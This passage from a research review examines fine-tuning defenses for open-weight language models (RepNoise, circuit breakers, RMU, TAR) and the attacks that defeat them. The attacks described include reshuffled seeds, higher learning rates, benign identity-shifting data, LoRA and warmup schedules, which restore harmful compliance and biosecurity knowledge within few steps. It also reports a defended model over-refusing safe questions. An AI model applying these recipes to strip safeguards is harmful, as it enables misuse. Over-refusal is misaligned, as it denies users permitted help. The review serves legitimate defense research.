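Strictly speaking, RepNoise probably removes no information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in models of this type, different prompts almost surely produce different last-token activations, and that ordinary gradient training preserves this. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activations. Their proof does not cover RepNoise's unusual loss, but two prompts producing exactly the same activations would be unlikely there too. So when Li and colleagues class RepNoise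 among defenses that eliminate harmful representations, "eliminate" can only mean making the information harder to use, for a probe or for further training.

More recent work explains the resistance differently. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, write that no existing defense of this kind comes with a theoretical guarantee. They find that the resistance of RepNoise and similar methods is most consistent with a loss surface that is locally flat for the harmful data, so training steps reduce the loss only slightly. Their evidence comes from Llama 3 models in a somewhat different setting, where the attacker restores hazardous biology knowledge. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also finds that local steepness matters, and that harmful loss can drop quickly if its gradients are large near the released weights.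 This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 proof, which treats large gradients as an obstacle for the attacker. If flatness causes the resistance, the noisy activations may be a side effect of whatever made the loss flat.

### Four conditions for a defense

Rosati and colleagues took their conditions for a successful defense from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group. The conditions are resistance, stability on ordinary tasks, generalization to unseen harmful examples, and trainability on harmless data.

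In the earlier paper, resistance is *strong* if no amount of training pushes harmfulness above the defender's threshold, and *weak* if the attacker runs out of budget before reaching that threshold. The unseen examples may come from the same domain as the defender's or, in the harder version, from a different one. Trainability is optional, since a model that cannot learn is still protected, but without it ordinary users would want to undo the defense too.

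The paper recommends setting the threshold at the original model's harmfulness before any attack. A weaker standard would only require the defended model to be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, but the authors do not consider meeting that standard an actual defense.

### What the first attacks found

In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7b-chat with one pass over 10,000 pairs. They attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples at three learning rates. A classifier scored, from 0 to 1, the model's answers to unseen harmful questions. The table gives the average scores but omits the middle learning rate, where the results were similar.

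| Model | Before attack | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 1,000 examples, highest rate | 10,000 examples, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

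Extra safety training, with 10,000 more examples of refusals, did not help. The adversarial loss consists of the stability and ascent terms without the noise term. Security Vectors, a defense for providers that control the training run, keeps a harmful LoRA adapter active during fine-tuning so that the model has little left to learn from harmful data.

RepNoise was the only method that remained effective in every column. After the strongest attack, it scored 0.12, against 0.73 for the undefended model. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, a GPT-4 judge rated the same answers 1.81 for the defended model and 4.27 for the undefended one. RepNoise did not fully succeed by the stricter threshold, though, because 0.12 is more than twice the original model's 0.05.

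The method also resisted training on toxic text. After the strongest of three attacks, toxicity reached 0.07 with the defense and 0.71 without it. The defense also worked on Llama-2-13b-chat and on four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, after separate tuning. But a low score does not always mean that the model still refuses. At two learning rates between those in the main experiment, the defended Llama-2-7b scored 0.00 because it no longer wrote fluent text. Some of the Qwen models broke down in the same way, and one answered a question about stealing corn by saying that corn is considered stolen "by people who are eating corn". A defender may still be happy with that outcome, since a broken model is useless to the attacker too.

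In the main experiment, the defense trained on the same examples that the attacker later used, which is the best case for a defender. Rosati and colleagues therefore ran further tests with unseen data. When they defended with one set of 5,000 examples and attacked with another, harmfulness at the highest learning rate reached 0.10, against 0.74 without the defense. They also left entire types of harm out of the defense and attacked with 1,000 examples of the missing type:

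| Type of harm left out of the defense | Undefended, highest rate | RepNoise, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Toxic | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.76 | 0.00 |

So the protection does not depend on training with the attacker's exact examples or topics. But all of this data comes from BeaverTails, and the defense did not protect against attacks that used other datasets.

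The defended model was about as capable as the original on standard tests. Its score fell from 0.46 to 0.45 on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and from 0.58 to 0.57 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. However, it fully answered only 71% of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as a request to define a bomb, compared with 88% before. RepNoise may therefore make the model more cautious in general, which the standard tests would not measure.

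To test trainability, the researchers fine-tuned both models on five harmless tasks that convert between text and structured data. On ViGGO, which uses descriptions of video games, the undefended model improved from 0.19 to 0.83 on a measure of word overlap, and the defended one from 0.20 to 0.83. The two models also performed similarly on the other tasks. ViGGO has only about 5,000 training examples, fewer than the larger attack, and the learning rate was the highest from the main experiment. These results rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that RepNoise slows all training, so whatever slows the attack is specific to harmful data.

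### Which layers and which terms matter

Rosati and colleagues think RepNoise works because it changes the model at every depth. The adversarial loss mostly changed the last layers, while RepNoise spread its changes more evenly. To test whether this matters, they froze some of the 32 layers while training the defense, so that the defense could not change those layers' weights, and then attacked the result:

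| Layers frozen during the defense | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 1,000 examples, middle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing layers 0 to 10 removed the protection completely. Under the weakest attack, the model even became more harmful than one with no defense, at 0.73 against 0.47. Freezing layers 20 to 31 hardly mattered. This is good evidence that the defense has to change the early layers. One result does not fit this pattern. Freezing only the last layer led to a harmfulness of 0.67 under the longer attack, but freezing the last twelve layers, which seem to include that one, led to 0.13. The defense is also sensitive to the random seed, so differences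 between single runs like these may be partly luck.

Freezing shows where the weights have to change, but it blocks the effects of all three terms in those layers, so it doesn't show which change in the activations matters. Removing one term at a time is more informative. Without the noise term, harmfulness after 1,000 examples was still 0.08 at the lowest learning rate but 0.32 at the highest, where it reached 0.71 after 10,000 examples. Without the ascent term, all three attacks succeeded, with scores of 0.74 to 0.77. (The paper's table labels these rows ambiguously, so this reading follows its text.) The noise term therefore contributes a lot against strong attacks, as the causal claim would predict, but it does not protect the model without the ascent term.

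The adversarial-loss control left the structure of harmful activations intact and failed, but this does not establish that the structure is what matters. The control lacked the noise term, and it also apparently applied gradient ascent only at the output, whereas RepNoise applies it at every layer. The missing noise alone therefore cannot account for the failure. When the researchers kept the noise term and removed the layer-by-layer ascent, harmfulness rose to 0.44 even under the weakest attack.

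### What happened to the separation

The researchers examined the geometry in two ways. First, they projected last-layer activations for 100 harmful and harmless samples onto the two directions of greatest variation. In the undefended model and under the adversarial loss, the harmful samples were spread out in both directions. After RepNoise, they were much closer together but still separable from the harmless samples along one direction. The defense had reduced the differences among harmful texts more than the difference between harmful and harmless ones, as one would expect from its loss.

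Second, they trained linear probes on 15,000 BeaverTails examples to predict whether a text was harmful from activations averaged over the text. The probes were less accurate on a model defended with RepNoise than on the undefended model, and attacking the defended model did not restore their accuracy. They take this as evidence that RepNoise removes information about harmfulness and that harmful fine-tuning does not bring it back.

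However, these probes used an earlier version of the defense, with $\beta = 4$. In the tuning experiments, a model with that setting was barely protected, reaching a harmfulness of 0.65 under the strongest attack. When the authors repeated the probes with $\beta = 0.001$, the setting used for the main results, average accuracy was 0.003 lower than for the undefended model, which was not a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.065$).

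| Setting | Change in probe accuracy | Harmfulness after the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 4$ | Clear drop | 0.65 |
| $\beta = 0.001$ | Drop of 0.003 | 0.12 |

The version that gave strong protection left detection of harmful text almost unchanged, while the one that made harmful text harder to detect gave little protection. This counts against the claim that RepNoise works by removing information about harmfulness, at least as linear probes measure it. It is also evidence against the simplest form of the separability account, because resistance changed enormously while separation hardly changed.

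The probes also reveal little about why attacks work. Attacking the undefended model raised its harmfulness from 0.05 to above 0.7 without making its probes more accurate, so it is unsurprising that attacking a defended model didn't make them more accurate either. The researchers think harmful fine-tuning uses information the model already has, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that recognition of harm mostly survives.

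These results do not directly test the separability account. The account concerns prompts, which the model processes before it writes anything, but the probes took questions together with their answers as input and predicted whether the *answer* was harmful. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the style of a refusal. RepNoise also excludes question tokens from its noise and ascent terms by design, so prompts might have stayed as separable as before, or their representations might have changed in a way that nobody measured.

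The results fit better with a version of the account in which an attack's speed depends on how the model represents differences among harmful texts, not on how far it separates harmful text from harmless text. On this view, an attack is quick when the model already represents different harmful answers in distinct and usable ways, and slow when the attack must first rebuild those distinctions. The evidence is still thin. It is mainly a plot of one layer in one model, with no measurement of how much the harmful cluster shrank and no test of whether more shrinkage brings more resistance.

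The researchers also plotted the activations of a RepNoise model after a successful attack that used a higher learning rate. If the attacker had to restore what the defense removed, the activations should have looked like those of the undefended model again. This is roughly what happened when an attack broke the adversarial-loss defense. With RepNoise, harmful and harmless samples instead collapsed together onto a narrow shape, so the model became harmful again without returning to its original arrangement of activations.

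## Representation noising under reordered, longer and shifted attacks

Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, were also the first to break it. In an appendix, they raised the attacker's learning rate to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly four times the main experiment's maximum of $8 \times 10^{-5}$. With 10,000 harmful examples, harmfulness reached 0.74, about the same as for a model with no defense. Even at $8 \times 10^{-5}$, a second pass over the data could be enough to break the defense. RepNoise also failed when the attack used HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful instructions, and a defense trained on harmful questions and answers did not protect against attacks with toxic text.

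The results also depended on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The defense survived three passes at $8 \times 10^{-5}$ with seed 17 but failed within one with seed 7. The main results used seed 42. Changing the seed probably affected the defense and not the attack, because the defense draws random noise vectors, while the original attack code made no random choices. The authors note that this sensitivity makes good defenses harder to find.

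RepNoise can therefore fail because the attacker trains for longer or uses different data, or by chance. These failures have different consequences for the causal claim that changing the geometry changes how easily a model loses refusal.

### The same attack in a different order

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested how much chance alone could change the results of an attack. They attacked the defended Llama-2-7b-chat that Rosati and colleagues had released, using the original code, data, learning rates and harmfulness classifier, and reproduced the published scores. They then turned on data shuffling, which the original code had disabled, and ran each attack five times with different seeds, so that the runs differed only in the order in which the model saw the harmful examples.

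At learning rates of $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. In the original experiment, the undefended model scored 0.72 to 0.74 for harmfulness at these rates, and the defended model scored 0.10 to 0.13. These published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine, but they reflected only one of many possible orders of the attack data. Qi and colleagues report no such complete failure at the lowest rate, $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

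It is unclear why the order matters so much. Each update used only four examples, and the learning rate rose during the first tenth of the attack and then declined, so the order determines which examples are used for the largest updates. Perhaps an unlucky early sequence is enough to push the model out of the region where harmful training makes little progress, but nobody has tested this.

An attacker needs only one success. If a random order succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

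$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$, at least one of five attempts succeeds 67% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time. The attacker needs $1/p = 5$ attempts on average, so a defense that stops four out of five attacks only multiplies the attacker's expected compute by five. Qi and colleagues estimate that the 10,000-example attack takes about $9 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, which a single modern GPU can perform in minutes. They recommend judging a defense by its worst run, since a defender cannot control the attacker's seed.

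### A corrected attack

Qi and colleagues also rewrote the attack using Hugging Face's standard fine-tuning software, keeping the same released model, data and learning rates. These attacks succeeded more consistently, and the defended model was as vulnerable to them as the undefended one.

Part of the reason may be a mistake in the original attack code, which computed the loss on every token, including the question and the filler tokens that pad texts to the same length. If the answer takes up 50 of 200 tokens, it supplies only a quarter of the terms in the average loss, and the rest of the training signal has little to do with complying. The new code computed the loss only on the answer. But it also sampled the model's answers during testing, whereas the old code always picked the most likely next token, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mistake. The mistake may have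 been easy to miss because the original attack still broke undefended models.

Rosati and colleagues had also meant to test on unseen questions, but 75.3% of the test set appeared in the data for the defense and the attack. Qi and colleagues therefore built a new attack set of 4,986 BeaverTails examples and a new test set of 699 questions, neither of which overlapped with the defense's training data. Under the rewritten attack, the defended and undefended models again did not differ significantly, whether the attack used 1,000 examples or all 4,986. Qi and colleagues draw the same conclusions about RepNoise in the version of their paper published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

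This casts doubt on the earlier evidence that RepNoise generalizes. When Rosati and colleagues withheld whole types of harm from the defense, harmfulness stayed at 0.14 or below, but those tests presumably used the same weak attack code. The new attack set covers the same kinds of harm as the old one, so the defense failed without any large shift in the data.

### Longer training and new seeds

The experiments in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* cover a much wider range of attack budgets. The researchers trained their own RepNoise model and attacked it with LoRA, keeping the data for the defense, the attack and the test separate. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier averages between 0 and 1. The first results came from a single seed:

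| Passes over the attack data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise harmful score | 13.02 | 16.31 | 15.74 | 43.35 | 53.51 | 55.79 |

When they varied the learning rate instead, the score stayed at about 13 or below for rates up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, then jumped to 54.51 at $10^{-4}$. Both results suggest a threshold budget above which the defense fails. The researchers repeated two of the attacks with two more seeds. The table also includes BECON, the paper's own defense, which flattens the loss on harmful data and distorts its curvature.

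| Defense and attack | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 20 passes | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| BECON, 20 passes | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| RepNoise, rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| BECON, rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

With the second seed, the RepNoise model was already as harmful after 20 passes as the first seed's model was after 50, so the threshold varies a lot between runs. The means in the table probably also overstate how well RepNoise works. The researchers chose these two attacks because RepNoise had beaten BECON in them, which favors lucky first results. The two new seeds alone average 40.6 and 44.2.

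The paper doesn't specify what the seeds changed, only that the researchers reran "both methods with three random seeds". Since the methods are defenses, each seed probably produced a newly trained model as well as a new attack. The scores fit this reading, since the first seed did well against both attacks and the other two did badly against both. But a seed that affected only the attack could produce the same pattern if it put the data in the same order in both attacks, so these results can't separate luck in training the defense from luck in attacking it. BECON's small spread under the same attacks suggests that RepNoise is unusually sensitive, and that noise in the attack and the grading does not produce such large swings by itself.

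Failure under longer training damages the causal claim least, because the claim only requires that changing the geometry makes refusal harder to remove, not impossible. In the original experiment at $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the undefended model reached 0.74 after 1,000 examples, while the defended one was still at 0.12 after 10,000. With that data order and attack code, the attack needed at least ten times as many examples to reach 0.74 against the defended model.

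However, the claim does require the defended geometry to break down by the time refusal fails. Rosati and colleagues' plot of a successfully attacked RepNoise model cannot show whether this happens, because it covers only the end of the attack.

### Harmful data from elsewhere, and harmless data

RepNoise may have failed on HEx-PHI because it trains on BeaverTails texts and its noise does not extend to the activations that HEx-PHI texts produce. Those activations would then have largely ordinary geometry, and the causal claim would predict that the attack succeeds. If the activations were instead as noisy on HEx-PHI as on BeaverTails and the model still learned quickly from HEx-PHI, that would be evidence against the claim. Measuring the defended model's activations on both datasets before the attack would be enough to distinguish these cases.

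Harmless data is a bigger problem for RepNoise. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the released model on two sets of 100 examples, neither of which contained harmful requests. One set gave the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent. The other consisted of ordinary Alpaca instructions that an earlier method had selected by comparing internal representations. After 25 passes over either set, the model largely went back to answering harmful questions from the BeaverTails, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench benchmarks. Each run took about 50 updates with batches of 64, and the researchers estimate that it used less than half the computation of the attack with 10,000 harmful examples.

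They argue that a model cannot have lost an ability if training on unrelated data brings it back. A hundred everyday instructions do not contain answers to harmful questions, so the model must still have had what it needed to write those answers. This agrees with the probe results for the same RepNoise setting, where accuracy at detecting harmful text had fallen by only 0.003. But these benchmarks mostly measure whether the model complies, and general knowledge may be enough to write an answer that a classifier flags. RepNoise could therefore have removed some more specific knowledge without affecting these results.

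Rosati and colleagues had found the opposite, reporting that RepNoise mitigates attacks that use either identity-shifting or ordinary harmless data. Differences in the choice of examples, the number of passes or the prompt format might explain the disagreement. Qi and colleagues matched the prompt template to each training set here but kept the original format in their shuffled attacks, so the data and the template changed together. They tested prompt templates separately on a different defense, so it is unclear how much the template contributed here.

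Rosati and colleagues did find a milder version of the problem. They fine-tuned the defended model separately on each of five harmless structured-data tasks, then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate. Harmfulness reached 0.27 after the CACAPO task, compared with 0.08 when they attacked the defended model directly. It was 0.08 or less after each of the other four tasks. They write that additional harmless training might undo the defense.

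Two of the conditions for a good defense are in tension, because a defended model should learn harmless tasks at normal speed, but harmless training can itself remove refusal. A defense that only makes it hard to learn from harmful text does not prevent this, whether it works through noisy activations or a flat loss. For the causal claim, this means that changing the activations on harmful answers does not control how easily refusal disappears in general. The claim could still hold for activations on harmful *prompts*, which RepNoise does not target and Qi and colleagues did not measure.

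The attacker can also change the training method. The original RepNoise experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers. Li and colleagues cite a later experiment by Rosati and others, the Reverse Preference Attack, in which existing defenses struggled against reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### What identical starting weights imply

The shuffling experiment bears most directly on the separability account. All five runs started from the same released weights, with the attack data in different orders. The weights determine every activation on every prompt, so any measure of geometry at release had the same value in all five runs. Yet in some runs the model became about as harmful as an undefended one, while in others it stayed much safer. Geometry at release therefore cannot determine the outcome by itself.

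This holds for Cohen's d, AUROC, the Geometric Fragility Score and any better measure developed later. It also holds for the rival explanations, because the flatness of the loss around the released weights and the sensitivity of refusals to weight changes are also functions of $\theta_0$ and so were identical in all five runs. The experiment therefore limits what any measurement at release can predict, but it does not favor another property over geometry.

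A defender of the account can reply that geometry sets the average outcome, or the average cost of an attack, and that the order of the data adds noise. The variance of the results splits into two parts in the same way:

$$\text{Var}(H) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H \mid \theta_0]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(H \mid \theta_0)\big].$$

Geometry at release could in principle explain the first part, the variation between models in their average harmfulness, but not the second, the variation between attacks on the same model. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between the averages of different models and 15 points between attacks on a single model. Then geometry could explain at most 100 / (100 + 225), or 31%, of the variance between single attacks. If researchers average over ten orders per model, the noise variance falls to 22.5 and the limit rises to 82%. A fragility score could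 therefore look useless in single runs and still be informative about averages.

Some evidence supports this reply. Under the shuffled version of the original attack, at least one of the five runs at each setting must have scored no higher than the published result, because that result lay within their range. At the highest rate with 10,000 examples, the published score was 0.12, so even if the other four runs all matched the undefended model's 0.73, the average would be about 0.61. RepNoise therefore probably lowered average harmfulness under this attack. Under the rewritten attack, however, the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one, so any benefit to the average disappeared at those budgets.

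Representation noising could still protect against smaller attacks. The smallest harmful attack that Qi and colleagues ran used 1,000 examples, or 250 updates, while 50 to 100 harmful examples are often enough to break an undefended model. A defense that raised the requirement from 50 examples to 500 would have looked useless in their experiment. They acknowledge that a defense may make attacks harder on average without improving the worst case, and compare this kind of limited claim to a safe's rating, which might certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

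To show that geometry determines how many updates an attack needs, researchers would need to train several defended models with different geometry and attack each one many times with the corrected code. They would count the updates each attack needs to cross a fixed threshold of harmfulness, then check whether a measure of geometry chosen in advance predicts the average for each model. They would also need comparison models trained without the noise term.

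The shuffled runs allow a second test that needs only one defended model. Successful and unsuccessful attacks on it start from the same activations, so researchers could track how these change during both kinds of run. If the defended geometry broke down only in the successful runs, and before the model became harmful, that would suggest that geometry plays a causal role during training. If it broke down equally in both, or only after refusal had failed, something else must have determined which attacks succeeded.

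## Circuit breakers, RMU and TAR: redirecting activations on harmful text

Representation noising tries to turn activations on harmful text into noise. Three other defenses from 2024 use more specific targets. RMU pushes the activations toward a fixed random vector, circuit breakers make them perpendicular to the old activations, and the first stage of TAR pushes them toward a separate random vector for each token. All three move the activations a long way. If that makes harmful behavior hard to restore, an attacker should need a lot of training to undo any of them.

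Only TAR was designed to resist an attacker who holds the weights, so the comparison is a little unfair to the other two. Many of the tests measure hazardous knowledge rather than refusal, because RMU and the main version of TAR are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which researchers call *unlearning*. The separability account is about refusal, so these results bear on it less directly.

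### Three targets for harmful activations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU (random misdirection for unlearning, or CUT in some versions of the paper) along with a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. RMU picks a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and trains the model to reduce

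$$\|\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}} - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2$$

on hazardous text, where $\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}}$ is the activation of the model in training and $c$ is a large constant. A second term keeps activations on harmless text near their original values. All hazardous texts share one target, so perfect training would give them nearly identical activations, far from those on harmless text. Cohen's d would be enormous, because the gap between the groups would grow while the spread within the hazardous group shrank.

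Li and colleagues intended RMU for closed models, where the provider can apply it after a customer fine-tunes the model and before serving the result. They found that neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts recovered the lost knowledge.

Circuit breakers come from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, who wanted to stop a model partway through a harmful answer, whatever prompt had triggered it. They considered RMU's loss but found that $c$ needs extensive tuning. Their preferred version, representation rerouting, compares each activation with the original model's activation $\mathbf{z}_{\text{old}}$ on the same text:

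$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}}\cdot\mathbf{z}_{\text{old}}}{\|\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}}\|\,\|\mathbf{z}_{\text{old}}\|}\right) + c_r\,\|\mathbf{z}'_{\text{new}}-\mathbf{z}'_{\text{old}}\|_2.$$

The fraction is the cosine between the new and old activations on harmful text. Once the cosine reaches zero, further change no longer lowers the loss. The last term penalizes any change in the activations $\mathbf{z}'$ on harmless text. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts it until $c_s$ and $c_r$ are equal.

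Suppose a harmful text has the activation (4, −1) and a harmless one has (4, 1), so the activations are 2 units apart. Rerouting could move the harmful activation to (1, 4), which is perpendicular to its old value and has the same length. The two activations are then about 4.2 units apart. Activations on different texts often share a large component, and rerouting removes that component from the harmful ones, so rerouting probably makes harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart.

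The harmful training examples are mostly answers without the requests that led to them, because a model that refuses harmful requests would not enter the harmful state the method targets if the requests were included. Circuit breakers, like representation noising, therefore change activations on harmful answers more directly than on harmful prompts.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. To restrict knowledge, TAR begins with a *random mapping*, which assigns each token a fixed random vector $\mathbf{r}$ and minimizes

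$$1 - \left|\frac{\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}}\|\,\|\mathbf{r}\|}\right|$$

at every layer on hazardous text, plus the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text. An activation normally depends on everything that came before it. After a perfect random mapping, it would lie along a line determined by the current token alone, which would deprive the model of the context it needs to continue the text.

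### Fine-tuning after the redirection

In tests by Zou and colleagues, circuit breakers reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmful compliance from 38.1% to 3.8% and barely changed its conversation score. The compliance average covers nine attacks and a condition with no attack. Some of the attacks directly altered the model's input embeddings or internal activations, but none involved fine-tuning.

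Che, Casper and colleagues ran that test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct: RMU, a variant of RMU with adversarial training, circuit breakers, representation noising, TAR, GradDiff, ELM and PB&J. They then attacked the resulting models with five kinds of prompts and six kinds of tampering, including pruning weights, perturbing activations and several forms of fine-tuning. The table gives some of the models' accuracy on the biosecurity questions and their scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

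| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breakers held accuracy near chance against every prompt attack, but tampering restored nearly all of the lost knowledge. Redirecting the activations therefore gave good protection as long as the weights stayed fixed. The four methods missing from the table also failed, with accuracy between 64% and 71% after the best tampering attack. TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but the model was barely fluent, judging by its conversation score, which is why Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable".

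The attacks were also short. A single update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The paper states that 16 steps are enough to undo current unlearning methods, although its listed settings include attacks of 25 and 50 steps.

The data for that single update came from biology papers without hazardous content, so the knowledge must have survived the defense, by the argument that Qi and colleagues made about representation noising. Perhaps the defenses had learned to respond to biology in general, and a small correction on harmless biology was enough to remove that response. RMU's result also shows that a failed probe can reveal little about whether an attack will work. Li and colleagues' linear probes could not recover the hazardous knowledge from the activations, but fine-tuning recovered much of it within a few dozen steps.

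Refusal was no more durable. Che and colleagues attacked eight versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained to refuse, including one with circuit breakers and one with TAR. They fine-tuned each on 16 or 64 examples of harmful compliance for at most 16 steps, and all eight were vulnerable. In Tamirisa and colleagues' own comparison, which averaged results over five fine-tuning attacks, the model with circuit breakers complied with 84.8% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. TAR reduced compliance modestly, to 63.9%, but also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

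These failures count against the idea that moving harmful activations far away is enough to make a model resistant. They are weaker evidence against the causal claim, which predicts that resistance lasts only as long as the changed geometry does. Che and colleagues did not track the activations during their attacks, so the first update may have returned them to their old positions and removed the protection at the same time. If so, a defender would need a geometry that is hard to undo, and none of these losses optimizes for that.

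### TAR's simulated attacks

TAR's second stage is an attempt to get there directly. It trains the model to stay safe *after* an attack, using an approach from meta-learning, where a model practices being trained. Each round works as follows:

1. Starting from the current weights $\theta$, run a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps on a copy of the model.
2. At several points along the way, measure how well the attacked copy resists, using a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ on hazardous text.
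3. Compute how the attacked copy's weights should change to lower this loss, and apply the same change to the original weights. This shortcut avoids calculating how each original weight affected the whole attack.
4. In the same update, correct the original weights so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

In one formula, TAR minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

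where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ combines the prediction loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and their values before this stage. The second stage contains no target for activations on harmful text. Any change there is a side effect of surviving the simulated attacks.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ strongly affects how well the defense withstands an attack. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues choose it to maximize the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when every next token is equally likely. With this objective, the defense eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack. When the objective was to maximize the attacker's own loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For refusal, they use the loss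 from direct preference optimization, so that the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

The TAR biosecurity model was trained for 750 rounds and then attacked in 26 ways, by default for 500 steps and with three random seeds each. After the attacks, its average accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose only from 28.1% to 35.2%. An RMU model's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 64.9%, and the undefended model scored 70.5%. TAR also reduced accuracy on general knowledge outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%.

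### How long TAR holds out

These are the revised results. The first version of the paper made a stronger claim of resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues reran three of those attacks, each 1,000 steps long, on the released model, five times each with the data in different orders. In the original tests, two of the three had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%.

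Averaging over 28 attacks also hid a known weakness. Both teams found that LoRA fine-tuning largely breaks TAR, so an attacker would use it, but only two of the 28 attacks did. If those two restored accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be just 28%.

Qi and colleagues then looked at why some attacks failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the attacker's loss spiked, and they suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. So they raised the learning rate more gradually, over the first 100 steps, and lowered it toward the end. The spike mostly disappeared, and the attack recovered most of the biosecurity accuracy in every run. The same schedule worked when the training data contained only biology texts that TAR was not supposed to affect, so TAR had not erased the knowledge either.

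Tamirisa and colleagues replied in an appendix to the revised paper and accepted much of the criticism. A bug in their data-loading code had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one, so their test attacks reused data orders from training. After fixing this, they too saw results vary at 1,000 steps. But across five data orders, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for about 500 steps before it began to vary, and they now claim robustness to attacks of hundreds of steps.

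They also retrained the models after Qi and colleagues found that the first biosecurity model answered more than 45% of the questions correctly when given the standard chat formatting, without any attack. The cause was hazardous biology in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. Cleaning the data removed this weakness, but the new model often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is. It solved 4.8% of grade-school math problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama. It also complied with more harmful requests than the original on two refusal benchmarks (32.2% versus 22.2%, and 18.8% versus 4.3%), so TAR's training against the recovery of dangerous knowledge had weakened refusal.

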